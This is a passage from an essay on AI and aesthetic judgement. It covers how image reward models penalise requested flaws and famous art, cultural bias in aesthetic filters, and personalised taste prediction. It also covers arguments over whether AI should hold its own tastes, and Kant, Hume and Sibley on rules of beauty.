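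Someone who approved of all the guidance might therefore still dislike how a model applied it. But written guidance can express distinctions that votes tend to hide. A designer could tell a system to make attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request. A reward model trained only on which pictures people like cannot learn the second part.

### One score for many tastes

Pluralists object that there is no single human taste to learn. Part of the problem is that Bradley-Terry scores can hide disagreement. If 73 per cent of choices favour pairing over induction, every reader might mildly prefer pairing and choose it about three times in four, or 73 readers in 100 might always choose pairing while the other 27 always choose induction. Both groups produce the same score gap of 1, so a designer cannot tell from the scores alone whether readers are unsure or firmly divided. A system that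 always uses pairing would give everyone in the first group what they usually prefer, but it would give 27 readers in the second group something they never want.

Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's choices. Suppose one person ranks three paintings A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The scores would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three paintings the same score, although nobody thinks they are equal.

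People also look for different things in art. Hu criticises predictors that reduce a multidimensional response to one number, and mentions the Japanese aesthetic of wabi-sabi, which values imperfection and transience. A cracked tea bowl might score well on that standard and badly on one that rewards a flawless finish. Averaging the two scores would give a middling score that reflects neither standard.

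Taste may still be learnable despite this objection, but designers have to decide whose judgements to combine and what the system should do when someone wants something the average person doesn't.

### When people ask for ugly pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what current image systems do in that situation. They took 300 ordinary picture captions from COCO, a standard collection. For each caption, they picked two to four of 12 qualities that people use to judge pictures, such as lighting, colour or clarity. They then had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the "bad" version of each chosen quality. A request for a table with food might become one for a blurry table with broken shapes and distorted proportions.

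They gave both versions of each caption to ten image generators. They then scored the pictures with HPSv3, a reward model for general human preferences, using the original captions. A high score for a picture that was supposed to look bad suggests the generator made it look good anyway.

| Generator | HPSv3 score when asked for flaws | Change from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 9.07 | −3.17 |
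| DanceFlux, Flux Dev trained further for general appeal | 12.78 | −1.11 |
| Flux Krea, trained on one team's taste | 7.71 | −4.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.54 | −5.18 |
| The same model, trained further on PickScore | 10.68 | −2.78 |
| Nano Banana, from Google | 2.74 | −9.35 |

DanceFlux changed its pictures least. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption matched the request no better than its ordinary picture did. Its training had also rewarded it for matching captions, but that was not enough to ensure that it followed unusual requests.

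The evidence against PickScore, another reward model, is weaker. Training on it clearly raised the scores of the supposedly flawed pictures, but when a language model judged them, they did not follow the request significantly less often than the original generator's pictures. The supposedly flawed pictures may have contained the flaws but looked better in other ways.

Nano Banana shows that a generator can make attractive pictures and still produce ugly ones on request. Its ordinary pictures scored about 12.1 on average. Flux Krea followed requests for ugly pictures best in the Flux family, even though its makers had also trained it on their own taste. Guo and colleagues suggest that a particular taste may leave more room for variety than an average one, but they note that Krea started from a less heavily trained version of Flux, which alone could explain the result.

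They also tested the reward models by giving each one two pictures, one made from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The model had to pick the picture that better matched a request for flaws. A large language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with people's judgements (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

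HPSv3 chose correctly only 38 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1, an earlier version, was right 57 per cent of the time, ImageReward 76 per cent and PickScore 85 per cent. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP, which were trained to match pictures with text but not to predict preferences, were right 91 and 97 per cent of the time. The requests were therefore not too complicated for models of this kind. Given a request for a blurry, distorted tower, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 11.56 and the blurry one that matched the request 0.17.

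The results vary too much to condemn reward models in general, since PickScore did about as well as GPT-5. HPSv3 does badly because it puts so much weight on general appeal that it often ignores the request. Guo and colleagues accept that its designers built it to do this, but they object to the aim because it serves what they call an "imaginary, abstract person" instead of the user.

The same thing happens with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited one face to look happy, sad, angry or afraid. HPSv3 scored the happy version 14.6 and the frightened one 10.6. When the caption specified anger, it still chose the happy face 81 per cent of the time. Training an image generator on such scores would encourage smiling faces, even in pictures of war.

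### Low scores for famous paintings

HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. Both are well below the average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures, by about 2.3 and 3.5 standard deviations. A poster by Guo and colleagues describes these two paintings and three lesser-known ones as all having negative scores, but only the lesser-known three do, at −1.25, −3.21 and −4.28. The mistake doesn't matter much, because the scores are fitted to comparisons, so the gaps between them are meaningful but zero has no special meaning.

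Reward models can also score the same painting differently. HPSv3 scores a flower study by Pierre-Auguste Renoir about 1.2 standard deviations below the average for Nano Banana's images, while HPSv2 scores it about 3.1 below. When Guo and colleagues used reward models to score about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a collection covering many styles, the artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated pictures. Some of the models scored them below even the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

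Someone might object that these models learned mainly from photographs and AI-generated images, so their scores for paintings are unreliable. Guo and colleagues reply that generators imitate historical styles, and that low scores will make them do so less, whatever the reason for the scores. This is a good reply if the worry is about what generators will produce. But it doesn't show that the people whose preferences trained HPSv3 would rank Munch below a glossy AI portrait, since they may never have had to compare the two.

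Others defend a mainstream standard because it keeps users safe or because most people want attractive pictures. Guo and colleagues answer the safety argument by separating pictures that harm or threaten people from pictures that are merely sad, grotesque or critical. They accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, as long as it follows a user's clear request for something else. They would also let users adjust the strength of the aesthetic training or turn it off. A designer could accept all of this and still learn the default from votes.

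### Whose ratings set the default

A default still affects everyone who doesn't ask for something else, and it can take effect before anyone trains a reward model. The non-profit LAION used an aesthetics predictor to select about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI then trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that selection. A filter like this keeps certain pictures out of the training data, whereas a reward model only discourages the generator from making them.

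In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used public records of the predictor's development to investigate whose taste it had learned. They found that its training scores came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They then examined the pictures that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. There were about 625,000 of these, roughly one in 2,000 of the selected set.

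To see what passed, they compared how often words appeared in the captions, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))]

A word's PMI is positive if the word is more common among high-scoring pictures than in the whole set, and negative if it is less common. Of the identity terms tested, those referring to women had the highest PMI. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely than average to pass, while those that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to pass.

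The ratio can hide large differences in the number of captions. The terms for white and Latin American people both had a PMI of −0.95, but the first appeared in 9,617 high-scoring captions and the second in 26. Terms for women appeared in 15,706, those for transgender people in 9, and those for non-binary people in none.

Captions are also an imperfect guide to what pictures show. Those mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to pass than those mentioning Europeans, but this may be because captions often don't say when someone is white. And a high score for pictures of women doesn't mean the predictor represents women's taste. Taylor and colleagues see in it the "male gaze" of Western art history, in which women appear mainly as something to look at.

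Museum collections gave them better information about the works. They scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. Of these, 60 showed Asian art, 49 came from the American Wing and 35 were European paintings. None of the 6,191 pictures of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached even 6, and none of the 13,054 pictures of Islamic art reached 6.5.

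Some of this may reflect a preference for flat pictures over objects, since the predictor scores objects such as Greek vases from photographs. None of the 30,011 pictures of Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either, which cultural bias alone would not explain, because that art is central to the Western tradition.

The second collection, WikiArt, is mainly modern art from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, so it gives a fairer test of style. Realistic portraits, landscapes and city scenes scored highest. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, known for his Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 by Pablo Picasso did, and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Few people would want a preference for Cortès over Picasso to decide what an image generator learns about art, even though a person may reasonably hold it.

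Adding raters from more countries would make the average less narrow, but it would still be an average. Taylor and colleagues want developers to stop treating one scale as a measure of beauty and to use several measures that describe what different groups value. They also warn that including more pictures of marginalised people in training data can worsen the harm image generators do to them. Itävuori (2025), in *The Computational Approach To Aesthetics*, considers the same data from museums' perspective and proposes experiments to show when a museum's pictures were used to train Stable Diffusion and to study how their cultural value changes as a result.

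### Learning one person's taste

If averaging people's tastes is the problem, a system could learn each person's taste separately. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested how well this works in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. They asked 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, to each rate 300 photographs of people, animals, scenes, buildings and plants from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

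A language model then asked each participant 35 questions, including which subjects they liked and whether a picture had ever given them goosebumps. Another part of the system used the answers to propose features that might matter to that person, and a language model scored how strongly each photograph showed those features. The final prediction combined these scores with the output of a neural network trained directly on the person's ratings. The researchers tested the predictions on 45 photographs per person that they had kept out of the training.

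They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. If someone rates two photographs 4 and 2, and the system predicts 3.5 and 3, the errors are 0.5 and 1 and their mean is 0.75. The full system's mean error was 0.549, about one step on the scale. The neural network alone had a mean error of 0.561, so the interviews and features reduced the error by only 2.3 per cent on average. For the photographs people loved, those rated 5, the error fell by 21 per cent.

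Each participant also studied five other people's ratings of 255 photographs and summaries of their interviews, then predicted their ratings of the remaining 45. The system beat the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people. The neural network alone also did so for 22, so the advantage over human predictors doesn't depend on the interviews. The average rating of the other participants beat the best human predictor for only 8 of the 30, which supports learning from the individual.

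Abe and colleagues think people predict others' ratings badly partly because their own taste biases their guesses. When a predictor liked a photograph more than its rater did, the predictor usually guessed too high. But the statistic they use would often show this pattern even without such a bias, because it subtracts the rater's actual score from both the guess and the predictor's own rating. Someone who guessed 3 for every photograph would probably also appear biased towards their own taste. The predictors were also strangers to the raters, and a close friend might have done better.

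When the participants rated the 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their original ones by more than the system's predictions did. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

Random variation could explain much of this. Suppose each rating combines a settled opinion with a passing mood. If a system predicted the settled opinion exactly, its error on the first rating would come only from the first mood, while the second rating would differ from the first because of both moods. If the moods are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the second rating's average error will be √2 (about 1.4) times the system's. The system could therefore predict the first rating more accurately than the second rating does, without having a better estimate of the person's taste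 than they have themselves.

Even so, the study answers part of the pluralist objection. For photographs at least, a system can learn an individual's taste from a few hundred ratings, and preparing the features cost about $250 in language model fees for all 30 people. The method helps less when many people have to share one result. A library of proofs or a public building can't change for each person, so someone still has to decide how to combine their tastes. Predicting a person's rating also doesn't establish whether the rating is right, and Kant thought a judgement of beauty claims to be right.

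Abe and colleagues worry that accurately predicting people's tastes could harm them. A model may simplify someone's taste and fix it, although their own experiment shows how much ratings change in a few weeks. Someone who rated photographs one week in their twenties might keep receiving pictures chosen for the taste they had that week. People might also come to prefer what the system expects of them, and some tastes may disappear once tastes become easy to compare. The researchers recommend that such systems show how uncertain their predictions are and where those predictions may differ from the person's real values.

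## The case for letting AI systems form their own tastes

A system that learns taste from people learns the taste they have at the time, and tastes change. Guo and colleagues point out that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected at first because they broke with what people were used to, and won recognition later. A reward model trained on votes from those years would have taught an image generator to avoid all three. Alice Helliwell sees this kind of history as a reason not to want AI systems that share our tastes completely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reach a similar conclusion based on what machines need in order to learn.

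### Helliwell's argument

Helliwell's argument runs as follows:

1. The alignment problem, as people usually state it, concerns all human values, so it includes aesthetic ones.
2. AI systems may come to value different things in art from those people value.
3. Creative work sometimes requires a departure from what people currently value.
4. People should therefore not want AI systems to match their aesthetic values completely.

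In her interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Helliwell argues that anyone who made an AI system share every human value would also have decided what kind of art it makes. She does not treat bad taste as equal to the risk that a powerful system kills people. She adds that discussions of alignment already use aesthetic examples, such as old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrators assumed that an alien would be attracted to the same woman as their readers, although there is no reason to expect this of such a different creature.

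Her evidence that AI could differ from people in this way is mostly about what is possible. Besides citing the reliance on texture described earlier, she suggests a system might have a different threshold for boredom. It could treat a tiny change as enough to make a picture worth producing, and so give a user almost the same image every time. But nobody would want that, so a difference in taste is not valuable in itself, and the argument depends on the claim about creativity.

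Helliwell borrows the idea of transformational creativity, which changes people's assumptions about what art is and what makes it good. Her interviewers suggest Igor Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* as an example, since its dissonance upset its audience in 1913. A system that matched that audience's taste would have kept dissonance at a level it could tolerate, so the system could not have written the piece.

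When asked to describe a new aesthetic value that AI might create, Helliwell says she can't, because she would not yet recognise it as a value. Her nearest example is the weirdness of AI pictures with extra fingers or misplaced facial features. She thinks people find these pictures interesting partly because no human artist would fail in that way, and some artists push their systems to produce more of this weirdness.

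This example gives her argument less support than it needs. The systems produced six fingers because they failed to copy ordinary pictures, not because they preferred six to five. The artists and viewers supplied the taste when they picked out the strange results. The example shows that a machine can produce unfamiliar aesthetic qualities by accident, but not that its own taste can lead it to them. Guo and colleagues, who also defend unconventional pictures, exclude unintended errors from their definition. They want a system to depart from popular taste when a user asks, whereas Helliwell's argument also covers departures that nobody requested.

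The interviewers also raise the good objection that Stravinsky's audience may already have valued beauty and complexity, and he showed them a new way of achieving these. A system fully aligned with those deeper values could then have written *The Rite of Spring*. Helliwell replies that researchers usually treat people's preferences and behaviour as evidence of their values, and people do not behave as if they value something they have yet to discover. She would concede the point if someone found a way for a system to detect such hidden values. Her argument therefore counts only against matching the tastes people express. It leaves open whether a system should match the tastes they would have after long acquaintance with the work.

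### Moderate value alignment

Helliwell presents her argument as support for the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment, the view that AI should match human values in some matters but not all. She describes Peterson as also rejecting the idea of aligning a system only where its values and ours would clash. Peterson's reason is that people can be mistaken about what is good. Many people want a nice life with plenty of money, for example, but a system that tried to make everyone rich might do a lot of damage. People can also misjudge what is good for the environment or for humanity as a whole.

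People's mistakes count against full alignment only when they are mistakes about what matters, rather than about how to achieve it. Someone who wants money because they expect it to make them happy may be wrong about the means, and a system that fully shared their wish for happiness could correct them. In the interviewers' example of an AI built while slavery was still legal, people were wrong about what mattered, so a fully aligned system would have shared their error.

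Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine another reason to doubt our values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people have less reason to trust a belief if evolution gave it to them for reasons unrelated to its truth. Dale and Saad show how such arguments affect the main technical approaches to alignment and favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what a system does.

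This is harder to apply to taste. Even if evolution explains why people like open landscapes, they aren't necessarily wrong to like them. The later admiration for Vincent van Gogh corrected a mistake only if a judgement of beauty can be correct, as Kant thought. Otherwise, people's tastes only changed. Helliwell doesn't decide whether people discover aesthetic values or create them. A weaker form of her argument can hold either way, because many people are glad to have acquired a taste for Van Gogh, whether or not earlier generations were mistaken.

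The more serious gap in the argument is that human error gives no reason to trust a machine's taste instead. Few of the possible departures from current taste are good. People's mistake about Van Gogh is a reason to keep looking at work they dislike, but it doesn't make any particular disliked work more likely to be good than the work they admire.

### Where freedom of taste would end

Helliwell wants AI to share our values when an aesthetic choice has moral consequences. In her example, an AI learns about restaurants that serve food in the dark, where diners notice flavours they would normally miss, and creates a similar experience by permanently damaging people's sight. The result might be original, and it might even change how people experience the world, which people value in art, but it would still be plainly wrong.

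This case is easy because it differs so much from the restaurant, where diners choose to sit in the dark and can leave. The AI's victims have not agreed to anything and cannot recover. A system's taste should therefore have no influence in the many cases where people have not consented and the harm cannot be undone.

A harder case is a public memorial. Suppose a system designs one for the victims of a flood, and its taste leads it to make the water look magnificent. Most visitors find the memorial moving, but some survivors feel it celebrates what killed their families. Nobody is physically hurt, and the city could take the memorial down, but the survivors never agreed to it and may have to walk past it every day. The water's beauty makes the memorial succeed aesthetically and is also what the survivors object to morally, so the system's developers cannot give it freedom over the aesthetic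 choice without giving it freedom over the moral one. A rule against anything morally troubling would be too broad, because it would also exclude novels like *Lolita*.

Peterson's own method for moral questions shows why the line is hard to draw precisely. He represents cases as points in a space, where similar cases lie close together, and applies to each new case the principle that governs the nearest clear example. Someone could extend this to the border between taste and morality. Suppose we score each case from 0 to 10 for the harm it does and for how hard it is to avoid. Let a clear matter of taste be (1, 1), a clear moral matter (9, 9), and the memorial (3, 8). Then

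distance to taste = √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3

distance to morality = √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.1

The memorial counts as a moral matter, so the designers should not leave it to the system. But if we think harm matters more and double its scale, the distances become about 8.1 and 12.0, and the memorial counts as a matter of taste. The method makes the judgement explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

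Designers could let a system follow its own taste when people can easily ignore the result, and consult those affected when the result is hard to ignore. The system would then have a good deal of freedom when drawing in a private sketchbook, for example, but very little when designing a public square.

### What interests people may teach a machine nothing

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's argument concerns how self-improving systems should choose what to learn from, so it would apply even if nobody cared about art. They accept that OMNI's method of asking a language model what interests people has worked in practice, but doubt that it will keep working as systems move beyond what people know.

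A person and a machine know different things and learn in different ways, so one may learn a great deal from an object and the other nothing.

In the earlier example of the screen with a hidden rule, most people would see static and look away. A machine that chose what to watch by asking what interests people would probably skip the only screen it could learn from. It could also choose things that interest people but teach it little. A detective story in which the least likely suspect is guilty may grip a child, but a language model that has processed thousands of such stories would learn almost nothing from it.

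Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that asking the language model for its own opinion would not solve the problem, because current models have no special insight into what they could still learn to compress and judge a text much as an outsider would. Human intuition is also of little help in subjects that people have not explored. The two researchers allow that people and machines may one day agree about what is interesting, but warn against assuming that today's language models are already close to that agreement.

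These reasons are plausible, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber did not test them by comparing a system that follows its own interests with one that follows ours. In the nearest comparison, from OMNI, borrowed human judgement did better, but results from small game worlds are weak evidence about unexplored subjects.

Even if they are right, a system could follow its own interests in private and use human taste to decide what to show people, as a composer may spend years on exercises no audience would enjoy.

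### Art made by machines and for them

Some requests leave a system no human taste to match. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, distinguishes two ways of prompting an image generator, named after figures of classical rhetoric. In ekphrasis, the user describes an image they already have in mind and corrects the results until they match it. In hypotyposis, the user gives a vivid description without a particular image in mind, and the system determines much of what the picture looks like. Arielli notes that a user may move from hypotyposis to ekphrasis as the results help them work out what they want.

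He compares this to hiring an architect. Clients rarely arrive with a complete idea of their house, and often want the architect to contribute ideas and guidance as well as carry out instructions. This suggests that a system could reasonably use its own taste to fill in what a request leaves open, and defer where the user has something definite in mind. This approach would also answer Guo and colleagues' worry that a system which imposes an aesthetic norm takes away people's ability to resist it. They raise the worry about popular taste, but it applies equally to a machine's.

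Arielli also describes how machine-made work changes what people make and how others judge it. In 2023 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of a competition and won third place. The organisers withdrew the award when they learned that the photograph was real. A local contest disqualified a real fashion photograph by Suzi Dougherty because the organiser thought it looked too perfect for a person to have taken.

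Artists may respond by avoiding a smooth finish, just as some writers now avoid the word "delve" so that readers won't suspect them of using a language model. Arielli expects that people will increasingly need software to tell whether a machine made a picture or a piece of music. Artists who wanted to prove that a work was human would then be making it partly for software to classify. The self-improving systems that Herrmann and Schmidhuber study need no human audience, because they produce things for their own use.

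Machines can affect human taste even when people dislike machine-made work. Arielli thinks a market may grow for work that people value because a human made it, as happened with handmade goods after industrialisation. If so, a distinctive machine taste might encourage variety by giving human artists a style to react against, though it might also push them away from styles they would otherwise have chosen.

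### Tastes that people cannot share

Many philosophers would doubt that a taste has any value for people who cannot share it. In *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, van der Berg describes aesthetic hedonism as the dominant view, despite much recent criticism. On this view, a thing's aesthetic value is the value of the pleasure or experience it gives. A picture that no person could enjoy would then have aesthetic value only if the machine enjoyed it. Helliwell accepts that today's systems probably experience nothing, but replies that a system without experience can still make things that people find valuable.

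Her reply works if people's tastes eventually adapt. *Artificial intelligence and aesthetic judgment* (2023) supports this hope by noting that aesthetic judgements have always evolved along with new ways of representing the world, such as painting and photography. Arielli gives a more specific example, suggesting that chess players who train with computers may adopt a more computer-like style of play. One of Helliwell's interviewers imagines listeners adapting in the same way to chords of twenty notes, which a pianist with ten fingers can't play and which might sound jarring at first.

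People can learn to like art they first rejected, but an AI system might develop tastes that humans could never share. It might make music entirely from sounds too high for humans to hear, and no amount of practice would help. Van Gogh's critics at least had the same kind of eyes as his later admirers. Cases like his are also a biased sample, because people remember the rejected artists who later succeeded and forget the rest.

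Finding the good exceptions would take work. If one strange picture in 10,000 were worth having, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 28 hours to see them all, and might still miss the good one, because work of the kind Helliwell has in mind often looks bad at first. A quick human filter would bring back the conformity that she wants to avoid. The best answer is probably to give a small number of unfamiliar works repeated attention, as galleries and critics already do, and accept that most of them will never prove worth it.

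*Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* argues that AI-generated works lack an intentional relation that a complete aesthetic experience requires, and so have less aesthetic value than works made by people. If this is right, the objection applies to all machine art, including art made by a system that copies human taste perfectly, so it gives designers no reason to prefer copying human taste.

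### Tastes that training data already supply

Another objection is that the question hardly arises, because developers train AI systems on things people made, and the systems absorb human tastes from them. Helliwell answers that image generators learn from whatever pictures are on the internet, most of which are far from our greatest artworks. This is true, but ordinary pictures reflect human taste too, perhaps most people's taste better than museums do.

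Helliwell's better answer is that two observers can learn different things from the same pictures, especially if they perceive them differently. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe and two co-authors (2026) connect differences between human and AI judgements with interoception, a person's sense of their body's internal state. Unlike Helliwell, they treat such differences as a challenge for alignment and look for ways to build systems with more human-like aesthetic processing.

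The objection therefore weakens the claim that AI tastes will differ greatly from ours, at least for systems trained mostly on human work, but not the claim that some difference would be good. If training data pull systems towards familiar tastes, designers who agree with Helliwell would have to encourage departures deliberately, for example by rewarding images that are hard to classify by style, as AICAN's designers did.

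### Tastes that nobody chose

People can read a written standard, but they may not know that an AI system has a taste nobody chose until it affects something. That taste could also be connected with how the system behaves outside art. Hu proposes looking for such tastes by studying how generative models internally represent beauty, emotion and interestingness, instead of relying only on ratings of their output. He calls this machine neuroaesthetics. He argues that the usual substitutes for aesthetic value, including human ratings and learned preference models, are themselves opaque and hard to audit.

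He is right that learning from people does not make a taste transparent. But researchers can check a model of human taste by comparing its predictions with what people choose. They have no such standard for a taste that is supposed to differ from everyone's. Even if they found the part of a model that responds to beauty, they would still have to work out whether an unfamiliar preference was a discovery or a defect. Hu's proposal is so far a research programme rather than a working test.

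Until such a test exists, the safest way to use a taste that nobody chose is to guide a search. A system could propose pictures, melodies or proofs that people would not have thought of, while people decide what to keep and the system gains nothing from changing their minds. The system would have less independence than Helliwell's argument might justify, but people could find out whether its taste has any value before they depend on it.

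## Whether judgements of beauty follow rules

Birkhoff's points for symmetry, Schmidhuber's formula and the 300 rules behind AARON all depend on someone being able to state in advance what makes a thing beautiful. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can. If they are right, a written standard will fail however carefully it is written and however many rules it has. Their arguments apply differently to systems that learn from examples, because people also learn to judge beauty from examples and rarely from rules.

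### Kant on rules and votes

In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant imagines a poet who reads him a work he dislikes, then cites famous critics to show that it obeys all their rules. Kant says he would stop his ears, and would sooner believe the rules were wrong than let them decide for him. Similarly, a cook can list the ingredients of a dish and correctly point out that Kant likes every one of them, but Kant still has to taste the dish to judge it.

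A formula for beauty would have to serve as a premise in a proof. If everything with certain features were beautiful, and a poem had those features, then even someone who felt nothing on reading the poem would have to conclude that it was beautiful. Kant thinks this is impossible, because a person who calls a thing beautiful has to feel pleasure in it, and no proof can produce that pleasure.

Other people's pleasure can't settle the matter either. Someone who sees no beauty in a building may hear a hundred people praise it and reasonably wonder whether he has looked at enough buildings, but their praise cannot convince him that he is wrong. Kant contrasts this with ordinary facts, where many observers' reports can be adequate proof even for someone who thinks he saw otherwise. His position therefore counts against both a standard that experts write down and one that designers derive from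 votes.

Yet he holds that a judgement of beauty asks for everyone's agreement. The passages reprinted as Kant's *On the Aesthetic Taste* explain how both can be true:

1. Someone who judges a palace beautiful sets aside whether they want to live in it and whether they approve of the vanity that built it.
2. If their pleasure depends on nothing of that kind, they can find no private reason for it, so they expect others to share it.
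3. Kant traces the pleasure to the imagination and the understanding working together freely, without a definite concept to direct them. People need both powers to know anything at all, so the pleasure is open to everyone.
4. Because no concept is involved, nobody has a premise from which to prove that the palace is beautiful. They can ask for agreement but cannot force it.

The third step is the weakest. Even if people share the same mental powers, different things may engage those powers in different people. Kant also admits that people often make mistakes in judging beauty, presumably because a private interest can influence them without their noticing.

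Kant distinguishes "This tulip is beautiful", which is a judgement of taste, from "All tulips are beautiful", which is a generalisation from many such judgements. A reward model that gives a new picture a high score relies on a generalisation of this kind about what people have liked before. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), Kant held that judgements of taste can never simply report how others respond.

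### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed that beauty exists only in the mind that perceives it, but he didn't conclude that all tastes are equal. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he wrote that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

Hume held that the rules of art are general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, so experience can overturn them. He thought the Italian poet Ariosto pleased readers despite his improbable stories and constant interruptions. If readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions themselves, these would not be a fault, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

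Most people's reactions are poor evidence, however, because most people judge carelessly or with too little experience. Hume therefore looks for critics who notice small details, have practised in the art, have compared many works, are free from prejudice, and have good sense. Their joint verdict is his standard of taste.

That gives Hume two standards, the rules and the verdict, and *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* asks how they fit together. Hume's illustration, taken from *Don Quixote*, suggests an answer. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume compares the rules of art to the key. The rules help show a doubter that critics have noticed something real, but the two men would have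 been right even if nobody had found the key.

Hume also saw why guidance in words settles so little. He observed that everyone praises elegance in writing, but when critics turn to particular cases, they discover that they meant different things by the word.

### How far expert ratings resemble Hume's standard

Training on expert ratings looks like a modern version of the joint verdict of Hume's judges. Designers could pick the raters by his criteria, for example by testing who notices a single altered bar in a sonata. Critics have often accused Hume of circularity, arguing that one must already know which works are good to recognise a good judge. This test partly avoids the problem because the tester only needs to know which bar changed.

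The raters' working conditions are less like those Hume had in mind. His critics return to a work several times, in a calm mood, because showy work often pleases at first but soon grows dull. A rater who compares two pictures and moves on to the next pair gives the kind of judgement he distrusted. He most trusted lasting admiration, such as that for Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

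Averaging also creates a standard where Hume thought there was none, between preferences that differ because of blameless differences in temperament, age or country. In his example, a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Suppose three readers of those ages give Ovid 9, 5 and 3, Horace 5, 9 and 5, and Tacitus 3, 5 and 9, and all of them give a fourth author 7. The averages are about 5.7, 6.3, 5.7 and 7, so a model trained on them would rank the fourth author first, although that author is nobody's favourite.

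The critics Hume describes must also consider what a work is for and take the position of its intended audience. HPSv3, a reward model, scored a clean picture above the blurred one a user had asked for, so it fails this test however good its raters were. Someone who doubts a critic's judgement can also ask what the critic noticed and check the work for it, whereas a reward model normally returns only a number.

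The most fundamental difference is that Hume's critics have the authority to set the standard, and a model of their verdicts does not. Hume gave critics this authority because he believed that certain forms naturally please human minds, and that good critics are people whose response is unobstructed. If the model disagrees with their settled joint verdict, the model is wrong. It could still be useful, since it might predict the joint verdict better than any single critic does.

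Hume may have been too confident about human nature. *Artificial intelligence and aesthetic judgment* argues that the way people interpret art in museums is not innate, and that art historians and critics developed it over time to serve particular social purposes. If so, experts may agree partly because they had similar teachers, and a model trained on their ratings would learn their profession's habits as well as whatever makes the work good.

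### Sibley's vase

The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave the most precise argument against rules. His *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make remarks in the first group, such as that a painting uses pale blues or that a novel has many characters. Remarks in the second group require taste, such as that the painting is serene or that the characters never come to life. Sibley calls the words that belong to this second group, such as "graceful", "delicate", "balanced" and "elegant", aesthetic terms.

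Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its colour, its curve and the thinness of its walls. What he denies is that any list of such features guarantees that a vase is delicate. He compares aesthetic terms with other kinds of word:

| Term | What is enough for it to apply |
|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles |
| Intelligent | Enough items from an open list, such as solving chess problems or mastering facts |
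| Valid contract | Offer and acceptance, unless there was fraud, duress or lunacy |
| Delicate | No list of non-aesthetic features, however long |

"Intelligent", like "delicate", is a vague word, but skill at chess always counts towards intelligence, and someone with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. By contrast, if a friend describes a vase over the telephone as pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, the listener can still sensibly wonder whether it is delicate. It might be insipid instead, since pale colours, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are typical of both.

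According to Sibley, a more detailed description would not help, even if people had a name for every shade and curve. The same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. In line and colour, a failed imitation of Degas may resemble a successful Degas more closely than either resembles a good Fragonard. The same seems true of proofs. Brevity helps make the pairing proof elegant, but another proof of the same length may be cryptic.

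He allows some exceptions. Ordinary features can rule an aesthetic term out, so a painting made entirely of pale pastels cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal* defends his main claim but describes it as misleading to call such features "conditions" at all. A rule may also work fairly well within a narrow class of objects, such as the rule that thinner glass is more delicate, other things being equal. A description of a face may also be horrible enough to leave no doubt that the face is ugly.

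These exceptions are useful to designers. A program that permits only pale colours can guarantee that a poster will not be garish, but not that it will be delicate. Written rules are therefore safer for excluding a few definite faults, or for making wine glasses, than for defining success in general.

Birkhoff's measure is the kind of list that Sibley attacks. Schmidhuber's formula is harder to classify, because it depends on both the object and what the observer has already learned. But a computer can count the bits saved without exercising taste, so Sibley would presumably deny that saving any number of bits guarantees elegance.

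### Beardsley's general criteria

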